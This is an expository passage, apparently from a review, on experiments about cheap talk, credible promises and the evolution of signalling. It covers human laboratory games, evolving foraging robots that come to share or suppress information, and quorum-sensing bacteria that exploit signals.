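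Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton let both players send messages in a game of Aumann's type. Players promised the efficient move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both had promised it, they kept their word half the time. They did so 96% of the time in a similar game where the safe move paid the same whatever the partner did, so that nobody had a reason to mislead. This comparison is stronger evidence for Aumann's argument than Charness's main result is against it, because the two games differ in the incentive the argument is about. It remains unclear why one written promise worked so well in Charness's experiment when two promises worked so badly in Clark, Kay and Sefton's first game.

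### Words compared with deeds

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared messages with information about a partner's most recent move against somebody else. They ran 13 sessions with 20 people each. Participants played ten rounds of each game and never met the same partner twice in a game. In each pair, one randomly chosen player either announced an intended move or had her previous move revealed.

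Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points in each game, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In the prisoner's dilemma, if only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. If both defected, each got 40. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare earned 55 whatever the partner did, and hunting stag alone earned 10. In Chicken, if one player dared and the other yielded, the first got 80 and the second got 50. If both dared, each got 40.

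| | No information | Message | Previous move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt: hunted stag | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag Hunt: both made the same move | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Chicken: yielded | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Chicken: one yielded and one dared | 48% | 53% | 44% |

Messages helped most in the Stag Hunt, where a speaker who plans to hunt hare has nothing to gain by promising stag. This fits Farrell and Rabin's account of credible promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages helped as much as seeing previous moves, although Duffy and Feltovich had expected them to help less because a promise to cooperate isn't credible there.

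The rise from 22% to 40% in the prisoner's dilemma may seem to contradict the argument that mimics destroy cooperation based on costless signals. But in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, and both senders and receivers then defected 90% of the time.

The payoffs probably explain some of this difference. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, a player who defected on a cooperator gained an extra 0.33 in Duffy and Feltovich's game and an extra 1.5 in Charness's. The cooperator got −1 in the first game and −3 in the second. Players who earned more did not multiply in either experiment, so the results show how much honesty people already had when they came to the laboratory, but provide little evidence about whether selection would preserve it.

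In experiments based on Crawford and Sobel's theory, people also tell the truth more often, and believe others more readily, than the theory predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, who used five states and let senders name any set of them, found this even when interests conflicted so much that no equilibrium conveyed any information. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, list two regularities from 25 years of such experiments: people transmit less information as their interests diverge, and their messages and acts don't match the equilibrium predictions. The evolutionary simulations also predict the first. The second could come from habits of honesty people learned elsewhere, which is hard to rule out when the messages are in a language they already speak.

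People who share a language can still develop local codes. Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer had pairs describe photographs of offices to each other over 20 rounds and paid them for speed. Long descriptions shrank to a word or two, and different pairs settled on different words. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both. When the experimenters merged two pairs, identification slowed down and did not return to its earlier speed in the remaining ten rounds. Each pair's code worked well within the pair but was of little use to outsiders, as in the regions of Zollman's grid.

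### Robots that evolve signals and responses together

Unlike people, robots controlled by evolving neural networks start with no concept of a signal and no ability to reason about the game. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Stéphane Magnenat and Laurent Keller evolved signalling and foraging together in colonies of robots. The robots searched an arena containing food and poison, which looked the same from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that others could see, but the light had no meaning at first. A robot's genes determined both when it switched on its light and how it moved when it saw blue light elsewhere, so they encoded a joint strategy for signalling and responding.

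The robots in each colony were either genetically similar or unrelated, and selection favoured either the best individuals or the best colonies. Communication evolved readily when the robots were genetically similar and when selection acted on whole colonies. The light came to mark food in some colonies and poison in others. When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, they evolved to light up in ways that misled others, and colony performance fell.

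These results agree with the theory that shared interests lead to a code and conflicting interests lead to deception. Some of the signalling systems that evolved were more efficient than others, and once a system was well established, it hindered the evolution of a better one. The experiments ran for some hundreds of generations, too few to rule out an eventual switch to a better code, but they show that an inferior code can persist even when every robot would gain from a better one.

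Mitri, Floreano and Keller then studied competing robots in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009). The robots first evolved to find food while flashing at random. Since successful robots gathered around the food, blue light became more intense there, and others evolved to approach the light. It was now informative, although no robot had evolved to inform others. Newcomers crowded the food, so selection favoured robots that emitted less light near it.

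This suppression never became complete. As the light became less informative, other robots gained less from following it, and hiding brought less benefit. Selection against the remaining information eventually became so weak that mutation balanced it. The robots settled into a state with a little information and widely varied signalling behaviour. Of these experiments, this one provides the best evidence of a stable end state, which depends on mutation as well as payoffs. In a model without mutation, the remaining information might have disappeared, or the population might have drifted among signalling rules with equal payoffs.

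### Bacteria that exploit signals and cooperation

Many bacteria release small molecules and change their behaviour when the concentration around them is high enough, which biologists call quorum sensing. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it triggers the secretion of enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. Any nearby cell can absorb the products, so a cell can save resources by not making the signal or by not responding to it.

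Stephen Diggle, Ashleigh Griffin, Genevieve Campbell and Stuart West tested two kinds of mutant bacteria in *Cooperation and Conflict in Quorum-Sensing Bacterial Populations* (2007). One made no signal but could respond to it. The other didn't respond to the signal, so it didn't secrete the enzymes. Quorum sensing benefited the population when the bacteria needed those enzymes to feed. But both mutants could spread when grown alongside normal cells, because they got the benefits of quorum sensing while using less energy to make signals or enzymes.

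The mutant that doesn't respond resembles the mimic in the prisoner's dilemma, but the silent mutant has no close counterpart in the cheap-talk models, where sending a message is free. The silent mutant shows that signalling can itself be a form of cooperation, which others may exploit even if every response is cooperative.

Diggle and colleagues also found that normal cells could prevail when cells interacted mainly with close relatives. This agrees with Skyrms's result on correlation between partners' types and with Floreano's results for related robots. The spread of the mutants in mixed cultures shows only a direction of change, since they have an advantage only when there are normal cells nearby to exploit. The molecule already had a receptor and an effect when the experiment began, so the experiment tests how well an existing joint strategy resists invasion and doesn't show how that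 strategy first evolved.
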